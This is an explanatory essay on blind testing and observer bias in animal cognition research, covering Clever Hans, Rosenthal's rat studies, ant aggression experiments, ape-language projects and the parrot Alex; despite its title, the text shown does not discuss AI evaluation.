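# Blind testing in animal cognition after Clever Hans, and its counterparts in AI evaluation

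## Rats labelled bright or dull and the bias of observers

In a blind test, the people who question, handle or score a subject lack information that they might otherwise pass on to it or let bias their records. The best-known case for such tests in animal research is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who in 1904 seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The questioner's head moved slightly when Hans reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping. Researchers call a signal like this, which is usually unintended, a cue. They speak of a Clever Hans effect when a subject succeeds by reading cues from people who know the answer.

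In most animal experiments nobody asks the animal anything, so it is harder to see what an experimenter could give away to a rat in a maze. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal thought that experimenters still influence their animals. He studied what is now called the expectancy effect, a change in results that occurs because the experimenter's expectations alter how he treats the animals or what he writes down. The suspicion was older than his work. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, Rosenthal (1963) recalls that when successive generations of mice seemed to learn faster and faster, Pavlov suggested that the experimenter had become a better teacher.

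In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) tested whether experimenters' expectations affect rats' performance. They gave twelve psychology students five albino rats each, all of one ordinary strain. They told six students that their rats came from stock bred to run mazes well, and the other six that theirs would run mazes badly for genetic reasons. Both stories were false, and the rats were assigned at random. The students then trained the rats in a T-maze, an alley that branches into two arms.

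The students with "bright" rats got better learning from them than the students with "dull" rats did. The same happened in a second experiment, which Rosenthal ran with Reed Lawson and which included work in Skinner boxes, chambers where an animal earns food by, for example, pressing a lever. Rosenthal gives p-values of .01 and .02 for the two experiments, meaning that if the labels had made no difference, gaps that large would occur by chance once or twice in a hundred tries. One of the experiments lasted an academic quarter. When the students learned of the deception at the end, those with "dull" rats agreed that the other students had been fooled. They said, "our rat, however, was obviously really dull."

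The size of the difference is less clear than the p-values suggest. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported that the supposedly smart rats did "almost twice as well", while sceptical readers have called the differences small and only just significant. The number of rats also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Rosenthal and Fode varied what the students believed about their rats. Percie du Sert, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting animal research*, define the experimental unit as whatever can be assigned to a treatment group independently of all other units. By that standard, the maze experiment compares six students with six others.

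### Handling or recording

Each student trained, tested and scored the rats, so the label could affect either the rats' performance, through how the student handled them, or the way the student recorded the results.

Rosenthal favoured handling as the explanation, proposing "very tentatively" that the students' attitudes reached the rats this way. In their own ratings, students with "bright" rats handled them more, and more gently, than students with "dull" rats, who found their animals less pleasant and described themselves as less friendly and enthusiastic. New Hampshire Public Radio's account leaves out Rosenthal's caution, and in it he adds that gentle handling is known to improve rats' performance. The ratings are weak evidence because they came from students who believed the labels. A student who thinks his rat is clever may remember being kind to it whether he was or not. A rat that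 learns quickly may also be nicer to handle, in which case the faster learning led to the gentler handling.

Independent evidence suggests that rats respond to who is in the room. The University of Lethbridge's *Male experimenters make female rats uneasy* reports that female rats kept closer to the walls and had warmer body surfaces when a male experimenter was present, even after they had met male experimenters often. That makes a handling effect plausible, though the study varied the experimenter's sex, not the experimenter's beliefs.

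Rosenthal checked the records and calculations across his studies. He found few net errors, but the more biased experimenters tended to make more and larger ones in the direction of their hypothesis. He worked from the raw data, which removes arithmetic mistakes but not generous decisions about whether a hesitating rat had chosen an arm. He also doubted that cheating explained the result, since the cases he knew of mostly worked against it. Some students with "dull" rats prodded them along, and a few handed in invented data.

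Two later papers, *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) and *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015), cite the rat experiment mainly as a case of biased observation. The experiment cannot show whether this interpretation is right, because Rosenthal and Fode did not use a blind scorer, someone who recorded the rats' choices without knowing their labels. A blind scorer would have made it possible to distinguish between the two explanations.

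### Doubts about the size of the effect

Most of Rosenthal's evidence came from people. In his standard task, an experimenter showed volunteers photographs of faces, and they rated the person in each one from −10 (failure) to +10 (success). Some experimenters expected average ratings of +5 and others −5, though all read the same instructions. In three such experiments, with 30 experimenters and about 375 volunteers, every experimenter who expected +5 obtained a higher average than every experimenter who expected −5.

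Rosenthal's wider figures are more modest than that startling result. He could analyse twelve of twenty studies in the programme for expectancy effects, and all twelve leaned in the expected direction, with a median p-value of .02. Among 36 experimenters who had no special reason to bias their data, expectation accounted for about 18 per cent of the variance in their results. Among 30 who had stronger incentives or more explicit instructions to bias their data, the relation was slightly negative, perhaps because they noticed the pressure and resisted it.

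Some early studies failed to find the effect. Ursula Ekren found none in her 1962 master's thesis, which used eight experimenters and 32 volunteers. Rosenthal replied that her experimenters might not have been aware of the expectations they were supposed to hold. This may be true, but the same could be said of almost any null result. Researchers also disagreed about whether experience reduces the bias. Ingraham and Harrington argued in 1966 that experienced experimenters are less prone to it, but a re-analysis of their rat data led to a somewhat different reading. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar raise a similar worry about the classic animal demonstrations. They point out that the observers were undergraduates with little or no training, and that professionals may do better.

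A more fundamental objection is that the photograph task had only one condition per experimenter. Real experiments usually compare two, and an experimenter who raises every score equally does not change the difference between conditions. When three groups of experimenters with different expectations later ran the task under two conditions, their expectations showed no effect on that difference. The objection is weaker when the experimenter knows which animals belong to which condition and expects them to differ, as in much animal research.

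Rosenthal also tested whether bias could be removed by giving data collection to assistants who did not know the hypothesis. Fourteen experimenters, half expecting results of +5 and half −5, first ran volunteers themselves. Each then hired, trained and supervised two assistants, who were not told what to expect. The assistants' bias correlated with that of their employers at .67. Rosenthal concluded that blindness is hard to maintain once people interact, and recommended removing the experimenter from the interaction where possible.

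### Bias in the record alone

A scorer can distort results without touching the animal, and then no control on cues will help. Cordaro and Ison showed how far this can go in 1963, in an experiment that van Wilgenburg and Elgar describe. Students watched planarian flatworms. One group expected active worms and the other sluggish ones, though chance alone had divided the worms. The first group reported on average 18 movements and 49 turns, the second one movement and ten turns. It is difficult to imagine a flatworm picking up that much encouragement. (Rosenthal did report that different experimenters can get different data even from planaria, so some influence on the worms is not quite excluded.)

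Tuyttens and colleagues, in *Observer Bias in Animal Behaviour Research* (2014), closed that gap by having observers score the same behaviour under different false descriptions. Because the behaviour was the same, any difference in the scores had to come from the observers. Holman and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that blinding affects the quality of behavioural data. Tuyttens and colleagues also found that only a minority of people at a major applied ethology conference knew that observer bias needs controlling, a result Wicherts reports with some dismay in *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* (2017).

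Van Wilgenburg and Elgar examined research on ants to find out whether trained researchers make the same mistake in published work. Ants of one colony usually tolerate each other and attack outsiders. To measure this, researchers put ants together with either nestmates or strangers and score their aggression. They expect little or no fighting among nestmates. The behaviour is quick and ambiguous. An ant may open its mandibles as a threat or to beg for food, and an observer who expects no fighting can easily miss a short bite to the leg.

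Of 79 such experiments, 23 (29 per cent) were blind, meaning that the observer did not know which colony the ants came from. Among the experiments with published information on whether nestmates fought, 11 of 15 blind ones found aggression between nestmates, compared with 9 of 42 non-blind ones.

Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also compared effect sizes in 33 experiments that gave enough data. Their measure, Hedges' d, is the difference between the average aggression scores for strangers and for nestmates, divided by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 1.38 in blind experiments and 2.76 in the others. Because it compares two conditions, the objection to the photograph task does not apply. An effect of 1.38 is still large, so ants plainly do tell strangers from nestmates, and van Wilgenburg and Elgar think that most of the non-blind results have the right direction. They worry about reviews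 that pool effect sizes and treat the inflated numbers as accurate.

### What comparisons of published studies can prove

Holman and colleagues extended the comparison beyond ants. They searched the evolutionary biology literature for pairs of similar experiments, one blind and one not, and extracted the effect sizes without knowing which experiments were blind. Of 93 pairs, 83 had usable data. The non-blind experiment had the larger effect in 53 of these, or 63 per cent, compared with the half expected by chance. After adjustment for the number of authors, the average effect size was about 1.36 without blinding and 1.07 with it, which makes the non-blind average 27 per cent higher. The estimated difference of 0.29 is imprecise and could be as small as 0.025 or as large as 0.55.

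Their second, cruder method used software to search life-science papers for p-values and for the word "blind" and its variants. In the 7,644 papers that gave exact p-values, blinding made no detectable difference. In the 12,710 papers where they could work out the share of results below the usual .05 threshold, that share was higher in the non-blind papers. Holman and colleagues put the difference at about 1.2 extra significant results per paper, which looks too high. They based it on a coefficient of 0.12 from a binomial model, and such coefficients are normally in log-odds. If this one is, the gap is two or three percentage points, or a fraction of one result per paper.

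This evidence doesn't prove that the lack of blinding enlarged the effects. Research teams chose for themselves whether to work blind, and those that did may differ from the others in other ways. In the matched pairs, for example, blind studies had an average of about 66 subjects and non-blind studies about 39, a difference just short of statistical significance. Percie du Sert and colleagues point out that when a small study detects an effect, the estimate is often too large. Small non-blind studies could therefore show bigger effects even if every observer were unbiased.

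Van Wilgenburg and Elgar counted an experiment as blind only if its authors said so, so some of the "non-blind" teams may have worked blind without mentioning it. They calculate that seven misclassified experiments would be enough to make their result on nestmate aggression non-significant, and they consider that many errors unlikely. But the errors might not be random, because a team that saw nestmates fighting had an awkward finding to defend and so more reason to mention that its observers were blind. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also could not test whether journals had selected blind and non-blind studies differently for publication.

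To show that observer bias affects results, a study must vary only what the observer knows. The false-label experiments do this with students. The closest evidence for professionals comes from medicine, where Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected clinical trials in which blind and non-blind assessors judged the same patients. As Holman and colleagues summarise the results, non-blind assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36 per cent for yes-or-no outcomes, 27 per cent for the time until an event, and 68 per cent for ratings on a scale. Because both groups judged the same patients, differences between laboratories cannot explain the gap. The figure for rating scales matters most for research on animal behaviour, where much of the data consists of people's judgements of what an animal did. Holman and colleagues accept that their own data are correlational, and rely on this kind of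 evidence when they call observer bias a probable cause.

### How often researchers report blinding

By most counts, researchers rarely work blind. Burghardt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 960 empirical studies in five animal behaviour journals and found that 6.3 per cent were blind. Papers from psychology departments were blind more often than papers from biology departments, which suggests that training and custom play a part. Narrower surveys give higher figures. Among 33 kin-recognition studies published in *Animal Behaviour* from 1987 to 1989, 27 per cent mentioned blind tests, close to what van Wilgenburg and Elgar found for ants two decades later. Holman and colleagues text-mined papers and found a share of about 14 per cent, with no sign of a rise since 2000. Some of those papers did not need blinding, because a machine took the measurements or because they reported no experiment.

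Reporting guidelines are the main attempt to change this. In 2010 the NC3Rs, a British research centre, first published the ARRIVE guidelines, a checklist for papers on animal experiments. More than a thousand journals recommend them. Percie du Sert and colleagues explain the 2020 revision, ARRIVE 2.0, which has 21 items. Blinding is one of the ten marked as the minimum. Authors should state who knew which animals were in which group during allocation, the experiment, outcome assessment and data analysis. This is more useful than "double-blind", which doesn't specify who was unaware of what. But the item only requires reporting, so a team that used no blinding can satisfy it by saying so.

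Recommendations alone have had mixed results, as Percie du Sert and colleagues admit, and requirements have done somewhat better. In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring a checklist from life sciences authors. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change, most of them biomedical and few of them about behaviour. Among papers with live animals, the number that reported on all the relevant items among randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions rose from none of 203 to 31 of 181. In matched papers from other publishers it went from one of 164 to one of 189.

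## Washoe, Sarah and other chimpanzees questioned by people without the answer

The most public quarrel over blinding in animal research came decades before journal checklists and was about apes that had learned to use words. Their teachers asked them questions, as people had with Clever Hans, and a chimpanzee can certainly respond to a questioner's unintended cues as Hans did. In 1917 the German psychologist Karl Marbe described Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo who picked out cards showing the answers to sums. The keeper, who had drilled Basso, thought that the chimpanzee was reading his mind rather than calculating. Marbe had the keeper set problems while thinking of wrong answers. According to a summary in Friends of Washoe's *R. Allen and Beatrix T. Gardner Bibliography*, Basso repeatedly chose the number that the keeper was thinking of.

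Basso's wrong answers showed that he was getting his information from the keeper. The ape-language laboratories of the 1960s and 1970s mostly tried to avoid using testers who knew the answers.

### Washoe names pictures

In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner, psychologists at the University of Nevada, began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She lived in homelike surroundings where everyone signed, which made it hard to tell what she knew. A companion who could see the same dog as Washoe might unintentionally prompt the sign for "dog", or might read a vague movement of her hand as the sign he expected.

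The Gardners designed a picture-naming test to prevent both errors. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok (1981) describe the layout in *Los animales sabios*, though they distrusted the results. Washoe sat in front of a cabinet and opened its sliding door to see a slide on a screen inside. One observer (O1) sat at the side of the cabinet, where he could see Washoe but not the screen. He asked her in sign language what she saw, wrote down the sign she made and posted the slip through a slot. A second observer (O2) watched her from behind a partition, through one-way glass above the screen. He could not see the slides either, and he wrote down his own reading of her sign. An experimenter in a separate compartment projected the slides in a random order, collected both records and compared them with the pictures.

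O1 was therefore both a blind tester, who asked the question without knowing the answer, and a blind scorer. O2 was only a scorer. The experimenter knew every answer, but he was comparing words on paper, which left little room for judgement. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok define a double-blind test as one in which neither the experimenter nor the subject knows which responses are correct, a definition they trace to drug research. That definition does not fit a naming test, because an animal that did not know the name could not pass.

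In 1984 the Gardners published results for four chimpanzees they had raised in this way. O2 now sat in a different room, and neither observer could see the other or the other's record. Each slide appeared only once, so a chimpanzee could not succeed by memorising which sign went with which photograph. To get credit for "dog", it had to make that sign for a dog in a new picture. The experiment was therefore a transfer test, which uses items the subject never met in training.

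Beran and Heimbauer (2015), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, give the scores as about 80 per cent for Washoe, 82 for Tatu, 81 for Dar and 54 for Moja. Even Moja's score is high for this kind of test, because the chimpanzees had to produce a sign rather than choose between two or three. With only 20 possible objects, a random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time.

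The mistakes also suggest that the observers were reading signs rather than guessing at the pictures. According to the Friends of Washoe summary, O1 and O2 agreed on wrong signs as well as right ones. If they had been guessing, they would have had little reason to settle on the same wrong word. The chimpanzees also tended to confuse signs with similar gestures or related meanings. An observer who somehow learned that a slide showed food, and guessed which food, could produce confusions of meaning. Confusions of gesture are harder to explain that way, because a hint about the picture would not tell an observer what shape the hand made.

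### Gaps in the naming test

Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok accept that the Gardners' procedure was well designed, but they list several ways in which information could still have leaked. The observers knew Washoe's fairly small vocabulary and might have guessed the next object even though the order was random. Suppose a test shows 30 objects once each, and an observer learns the answer after every trial, remembers them all and always guesses an object that has not yet appeared. On average, he will be right about four times, or 13 per cent of the time. Guessing alone therefore cannot produce a score of 80 per cent, though it could influence how an observer reads an unclear gesture.

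To keep such a tally, O1 would have had to find out the answers, and Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok thought he might. On his way to the slot he walked past the sliding door, and if Washoe had left it open and the slide was still on the screen, he could see whether she had been right. He was not allowed to change his slip, but he could learn to read her better and notice which objects were still to come. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok do not show that this happened, but their criticism of the layout is fair. An experimenter could fix the problem by switching off the projector before O1 stood up.

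They also suggested that the observers were relying on Washoe's other behaviour rather than her signs. If she usually smacked her lips at a favourite food, for example, someone who knew her could use that to interpret an ambiguous gesture. As evidence, they pointed out that the two observers agreed more with each session. Both could have been learning her habits, but they could equally have been getting better with practice at reading a young chimpanzee's signing.

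The Gardners partly controlled for this by using, in some sessions, a deaf person with no particular connection to the project as O2. This person had not spent months learning how Washoe behaved at the sight of food, but O1 and the experimenter still came from the Gardners' team. The outsider's readings, scored alone, matter most for this objection.

Washoe would not work with strangers, so O1 had to be someone she knew. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok compare this to parapsychology experiments in which the subject picks his own experimenter. The comparison is a little unfair, because familiarity is a problem only when the blinding fails. A friend can encourage Washoe or keep her in her seat, but he cannot tell her that the slide shows a shoe if he does not know.

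The Gardners also invited outside experts to watch. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok replied that these were experts in animal learning, when the job needed someone who understood subtle deception, such as a conjuror. They cite the magician James Randi, who said that the supposed psychic Uri Geller was happy to appear before scientists but refused to appear before experienced magicians. This is good advice about whom to invite, but it doesn't identify a cue in the naming test.

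Their charge of generous scoring applies better to other parts of the project. When Washoe answered "blue" to a question about the colour of a red ball, the Gardners counted the reply as correct because it was a colour. Scoring this way can show whether she knew what kind of word the question called for, but not whether she knew her colours. Washoe also once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainer, Roger Fouts, took this as a new compound name, but she may have made two signs in a row and meant nothing more by it. In another case, an ape made the sign for "drink" at its ear instead of its mouth, and the researchers decided that it was joking. The slide test left less room for such interpretation, because the observer wrote down a word and someone else checked whether it was the name of the picture.

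Two supporters of the sign-language work, Van Cantfort and Rimpau, published a long reply to the critics in 1982. In 2011, Allen Gardner and two colleagues published a guide to designing blind tests. The guide covers bystanders as well as testers, since either can lead a subject to the answer.

### Sarah and the tester who could not read

At the University of California in Santa Barbara, David Premack avoided ambiguous gestures by giving a chimpanzee named Sarah words made of plastic. *Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972) explains that each word had its own shape and colour, and a metal backing so that Sarah could stick it to a magnetic board. She wrote her sentences from top to bottom. She had about 130 terms and used them with 75 to 80 per cent reliability.

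Sarah answered with plastic pieces, such as a blue triangle, that nobody had to interpret, so a scorer could hardly distort the record. But the danger of cues was greater than with Washoe, because Sarah often chose from a few pieces laid out by a trainer who knew which one was right. When the choice was between "same" and "different", she would score 50 per cent by guessing, and a trainer's glance at the correct piece would be enough to help her. In her first "if-then" lessons she had only one piece and could not choose wrongly. Her 75 to 80 per cent is therefore not comparable with Washoe's score of about 80 per cent.

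Sarah's trainers knew they might cue her unintentionally. They noticed that she looked at their faces when she did not know an answer, so they refused to help and directed her attention back to the task. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok doubt that this kind of self-control works. Pfungst knew exactly which movements Hans was using and still could not stop himself from making them.

Premack tested Sarah with someone who did not know the plastic language. This tester presented a problem on the board and reported through a microphone which piece Sarah had chosen, while a trainer who did know the language listened in the next room. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok report that Sarah's accuracy fell markedly, but they give no figure. They also quote Premack, who was surprised that Sarah returned to a habit from early in her training, which she had given up at least ten months before. She put the right words on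 the board in the wrong order, then moved one or two of them before leaving the sentence alone.

Premack described this as a return to an earlier way of producing sentences. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok thought Sarah was looking for cues. In their view, an animal that depends on its trainer would rearrange the pieces until it could tell from the trainer's manner that the order was acceptable.

Sarah's shuffling fits both accounts, but her final sentences could show which is right. Her tester did not know the right order, so he could not have signalled it. If she regularly stopped at a correct sentence, she must have recognised it herself. If she stopped at random, she had probably been relying on her usual trainers to tell her when to stop.

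The size of the fall matters for the same reason. On two-choice problems, "markedly" could describe a drop from 80 to 70 per cent, which would leave her with two-thirds of her margin over chance, or a drop from 80 to 50 per cent, which would leave her with none.

The new tester didn't know the language, so he couldn't cue the answers, but he was presumably also clumsier with it than Sarah's regular trainers. Sarah was sensitive to how people worked with her. After she reached sexual maturity and became dangerous, her trainers had to teach her through a hatch in the cage, and Premack found that she refused lessons far more often. A useful comparison would have been an unfamiliar tester who knew the plastic words. If her accuracy had fallen just as far with him, the missing cues could not be the explanation.

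### Sherman and Austin ask each other

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and their colleagues at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta tried to remove people from the exchange. They taught two young male chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, to use lexigrams, geometric symbols on a keyboard that each stand for a thing or an action. In one experiment, one chimpanzee knew what food was in a closed container and had to tell the other. In another, one had to tell his partner which tool he needed to open a box of food. The chimpanzee who received the message did not know the answer, so he could not give it away as a human questioner might.

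The researchers also ran trials without the keyboard. If the chimpanzees were communicating through looks and gestures, they should have managed without it. They did much worse, which suggests that the symbols carried the information.

But a person was still in the room. The researchers reported that the chimpanzees tended to play and were easily distracted without one, so in the food experiment someone held both animals on leads throughout. Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok point out that this person could learn what was in the container from the first chimpanzee's symbol and then guide the second with a sound, a touch or a pull on the lead.

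The keyboard control does not rule this out. When the keyboard is off, neither the handler nor the second chimpanzee gets the information, so communication would fail whether the message normally passed straight from one chimpanzee to the other or went from the symbol to the handler and then through the lead. To tell these apart, the experimenters would need a handler who could not see the keyboard, or no handler at all.

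In the tool experiment, an experimenter who knew the answer was present for most trials. The researchers reported a high success rate when the experimenter was either blind or absent, but Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok complain that the researchers did not say how often he was absent. The difference matters because an experimenter who can see the keyboard is no longer blind once the first chimpanzee presses a key.

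Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok also argue that the chimpanzees might have been repeating behaviour they had learned while an informed person was there. This is less convincing. The partner might hand over a tool out of habit when the keyboard lights up, but he could not know from habit which tool the other chimpanzee needs on that trial.

Sherman later passed a stricter test of his vocabulary, though not of his exchanges with Austin. Once a year from 1999 to 2008, Beran and Heimbauer tested him and other chimpanzees on a computer. A photograph or a lexigram appeared, and the chimpanzee used a joystick to pick its match from four options, so a guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right. The experimenter could not see the screen and learned the result only when the computer played a tone. All the chimpanzees retained some of their vocabulary over the decade. In an earlier test, at age 25, Sherman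 could identify about 35 items.

Savage-Rumbaugh's group tested Kanzi, a bonobo who responded to spoken English. A person speaking to him might look towards the object he was supposed to fetch, and so might anyone else in the room who understood the request. In the blind trials of spoken sentences, the speaker therefore sat out of sight behind a one-way mirror, and the people with Kanzi wore headphones playing music so that they could not hear the request. These precautions did not by themselves blind the scorer who decided whether Kanzi had carried out the request. That would require someone to describe his actions without hearing it.

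### Whether a blind test can ever be good enough

Some critics rejected blind tests entirely. In 1978 Sebeok, in *Looking in the Destination for What Should Have Been Sought*, called the objectivity of the double-blind method "altogether illusory". He was commenting on a dispute between two ape laboratories. The Gardners had argued that Clever Hans cues were the simplest explanation for the results of the Lana project, in which a chimpanzee named Lana communicated through a computer, and had claimed that their own procedures ruled out such cues. Sebeok thought the Gardners' work was open to the same criticism. A reply in The New York Review of Books to Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, similarly called the double-blind test "a magic device".

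Sebeok and Umiker-Sebeok report that Heini Hediger, a former director of the Zurich zoo, compared eliminating the Clever Hans effect to squaring the circle. He argued that every experimental method is a human method, so it always involves some human influence on the animal.

Hediger is right that the influence never disappears, but most of it is harmless to a naming test. A person's presence may make a chimpanzee calm, bored or eager to please, but that doesn't help it choose among several dozen signs. To cue the right sign, information about the particular slide has to reach the animal, and an experimenter can look for ways this might happen. The objections about the open door and the lead are useful because they identify specific ways. The general claim that blinding is an illusion applies equally to every animal experiment, so it can't help anyone decide which results to trust.

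Premack (1980), in *Representational Capacity and Accessibility of Knowledge*, defended a more practical standard, which he took from his teacher, the philosopher Herbert Feigl. Researchers can infer an ability from tests that fall short of proof if the tests are reliable enough. If they insist on irrefutable evidence, they may never study the ability at all. This is sensible, but it doesn't excuse leaving a known flaw in a test when a screen would fix it.

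### Why names are not sentences

Naming every slide correctly would not show whether a chimpanzee understands grammar, because it gives only one sign for each picture. Grammar concerns how words combine. For example, "Mary gives Randy" and "Randy gives Mary" use the same words, but their order determines who gets the fruit.

The naming results can therefore hold even if the best-known charge of cueing is correct. That charge came from Herbert Terrace's study of the chimpanzee Nim and concerned signing in conversation, where a teacher who signs first gives the ape signs to copy. In the slide test, O1 only asked what the chimpanzee saw, and he did not know the answer.

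Premack also had a mixed view of his own animals. By 1980 he thought that language-trained apes had shown "painfully little syntactic competence", but he was impressed by what their words meant to them. In one series of experiments, he gave four chimpanzees part of a fruit, such as an apple seed, and had them choose which of two other items came from the same fruit. When he replaced these items with the plastic tokens that named the fruits, the chimpanzees did as well as they had with whole fruits, and better than with parts such as a stem or a seed. In a related test, Premack and Premack showed Sarah the word for "apple", a blue triangle, and asked her to describe it. She gave it the attributes she had earlier given to a real apple.

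These experiments suggest that the plastic pieces reminded the chimpanzees of the fruits themselves and were not only a means of getting food. The experiments also offered only two choices at a time, so the doubt raised by Sarah's test with the uninformed tester applies to them too. Repeating them with an uninformed tester would show how much of the result depended on the people in the room.

Premack and Premack did claim that Sarah understood some grammar. They taught her to follow instructions such as "Sarah insert apple pail", joined two of these together, and then removed the repeated words to leave "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish". She put the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish. They argue that she must have understood how the sentence was organised, because "pail" and "banana" stand next to each other but do not belong together. However, she could also have been right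 every time by following a simpler rule, putting each fruit into the container named immediately after it, without any idea of subjects and predicates. A blind tester could rule out cues but could not tell which rule she was following.

An animal can evidently learn rules about order without much grasp of meaning, just as it can learn names without learning those rules. According to Beran and Heimbauer, Lana learned to tell grammatically correct sequences of lexigrams from incorrect ones but did not show that she understood the symbols as concepts.

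Removing people from an exchange still leaves open what the symbols mean to the animals. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, responded to the report on Sherman and Austin by training two pigeons to do something similar. In each exchange, one pigeon asked about a colour hidden from it and the other answered with symbols. The birds kept going without human intervention, so they had less opportunity to pick up cues from people than chimpanzees held on leads by a handler. Yet few people would conclude that pigeons have language. Evidence that Sherman's symbols meant more to him than the pigeons' did to them has to come from other tests, such as those in which he used lexigrams to ask for things that were not there, or matched them to objects he could only touch or smell.

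## Alex the parrot and the separation of teachers from testers

In 1980 Sebeok held a conference in New York on the Clever Hans effect. Irene Pepperberg, a theoretical chemist who had turned to animal behaviour, was in the audience. Three years earlier she had bought a young African Grey parrot, whom she named Alex, at a pet shop in the Chicago area and begun teaching him to answer questions in English (Talbot, 2008, *Birdbrain*).

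An observer had to watch Washoe to read her signs, but a listener can report a parrot's spoken answer while facing away from both the bird and whatever it is naming. Pepperberg used this in her tests of Alex. She also made sure that the people who tested him on a topic had never taught it to him.

### Training with a model and a rival

Pepperberg adapted her teaching method from the German ethologist Dietmar Todt and describes it in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* (2021). While the parrot watches, a trainer holds up something it wants, such as a cork, and asks another person what it is. If he says "cork", he gets the cork. If he says something else, the trainer scolds him and briefly hides the cork. He is both a model for the parrot and its rival for the cork and the trainer's attention. The two people then swap roles, and the parrot takes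 turns as well. In Todt's version the people never swapped roles, and each parrot would talk only to its own trainer, whereas Pepperberg's birds answered anyone. Without the role swap she could hardly have separated teachers from testers, because Alex would have ignored a tester who had not taught him.

### How a same/different test worked

In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg (1987) tested whether Alex could say how two objects were alike or unlike. A tester held up a pair and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" Alex had to answer "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah" ("matter"), his word for material. For a yellow rawhide pentagon and a grey wooden pentagon, the right answer to "What's same?" was "shape", not "five-corner", his name for a pentagon. Premack, Sarah's trainer, had suggested that only primates were likely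 to manage this kind of comparison.

Alex's trainers taught him the task with a small set of objects, all red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. He took four months to learn to say "colour" and "shape" on their own and nine months to learn "mah-mah". Pepperberg did not start testing until he could say all three.

The tests ran from February 1984 to April 1986. Before each session, the principal trainer listed the objects that might appear in it. A student who took no part in the testing then chose the questions, made up the pairs and put everything in random order. A secondary trainer who had never taught Alex same/different showed him the objects and asked the questions. Each session included only one same/different question, or occasionally two, mixed with others such as "What colour?" and "How many?" or asked during a lesson on something else. Alex averaged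 between one and four same/different questions a week.

The principal trainer sat in a corner of the room with her back to Alex, so she did not know what the tester was showing him. When Alex spoke, the trainer repeated aloud the word she had heard. If it was correct, the tester praised Alex and gave him the objects, or let him ask for something he liked better. If it was wrong or unclear, the tester took the objects away, turned her head and said "No!" She showed him the same pair again until he got it right.

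The principal trainer therefore did not know the correct answer when she judged what word Alex had said, which was the part of the scoring that needed judgement. She presumably heard the question, so she knew which three words to expect. The tester could see the objects and knew the correct answer. This arrangement divides work that too often falls to one person, according to Beran (2012), who complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* of an experimenter who prepared, presented, watched and recorded each trial alone.

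### The scores

Alex's first answer was right for 69 of 99 pairs of familiar objects (69.7 per cent) and for 79 of 96 pairs that included unfamiliar ones (82.3 per cent). With three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Pepperberg calls this a cautious estimate of chance, because Alex could have used any of the many other words he knew, but the first single word he said was always one of the three.

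She also gives a score that includes the repeated presentations, dividing the number of correct answers by the number of times the tester showed a pair. The results were 99 out of 129 for familiar objects (76.6 per cent by her figures) and 96 out of 113 for unfamiliar ones (85 per cent).

These higher scores are less informative. The tester kept showing a pair until Alex got it right, so every pair eventually got one correct answer. A parrot that knew nothing but never repeated a word the tester had rejected for that pair would need one, two or three attempts equally often. That averages two attempts per correct answer, a score of 50 per cent. Pepperberg compares Alex's result with a chance level of one-third, which is too low for a bird that avoids rejected answers.

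Alex got 30 familiar pairs wrong at first, and the testers made exactly 30 extra presentations. He got 17 unfamiliar pairs wrong, and they made 17 extra presentations. He must therefore have corrected himself on the next attempt all 47 times, a pattern Pepperberg does not discuss. A bird guessing between the two remaining words would have been right about half the time. Perhaps Alex usually knew the answer and had been careless, or had hoped to get away with a different one. But the tester also knew the answer and had just watched him miss it, and she may have helped him without realising. The scores for first answers are better evidence because they do not depend on which explanation is right.

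### New objects and new questions

Even the "familiar" pairs were not the ones Alex had trained on. The unfamiliar pairs were a stricter transfer test and included objects such as a pink woollen pompom, whose colour or material he might have no word for. The researchers left completely new objects on a shelf in his view for several days so that he would not be frightened of them, but nobody named their colours, shapes or materials.

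Alex could not have passed by memorising an answer for each pair, because the laboratory's collection of about 70 objects made a very large number of combinations. He also did slightly better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, although animals usually do worse on transfer tests. Pepperberg's explanation is that he was rewarded with the objects themselves, and a new toy was a better reward than an old piece of wood.

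Alex could still have used a shortcut that worked even for new objects. In the ordinary tests, the two objects matched in only one attribute (colour, shape or material) when the tester asked "What's same?" and differed in only one when she asked "What's different?" He could have ignored the question and named whichever attribute was the odd one out. Pepperberg checked this with extra trials. For example, the tester showed him a yellow wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle and asked "What's same?" The shortcut would have led him to answer "colour", but the right answers were "shape" and "mah-mah" (material). In such trials the shortcut would always give a wrong answer, while guessing among the three attributes would give a right one two-thirds of the time. Alex's first answer was right in 49 of 55 trials.

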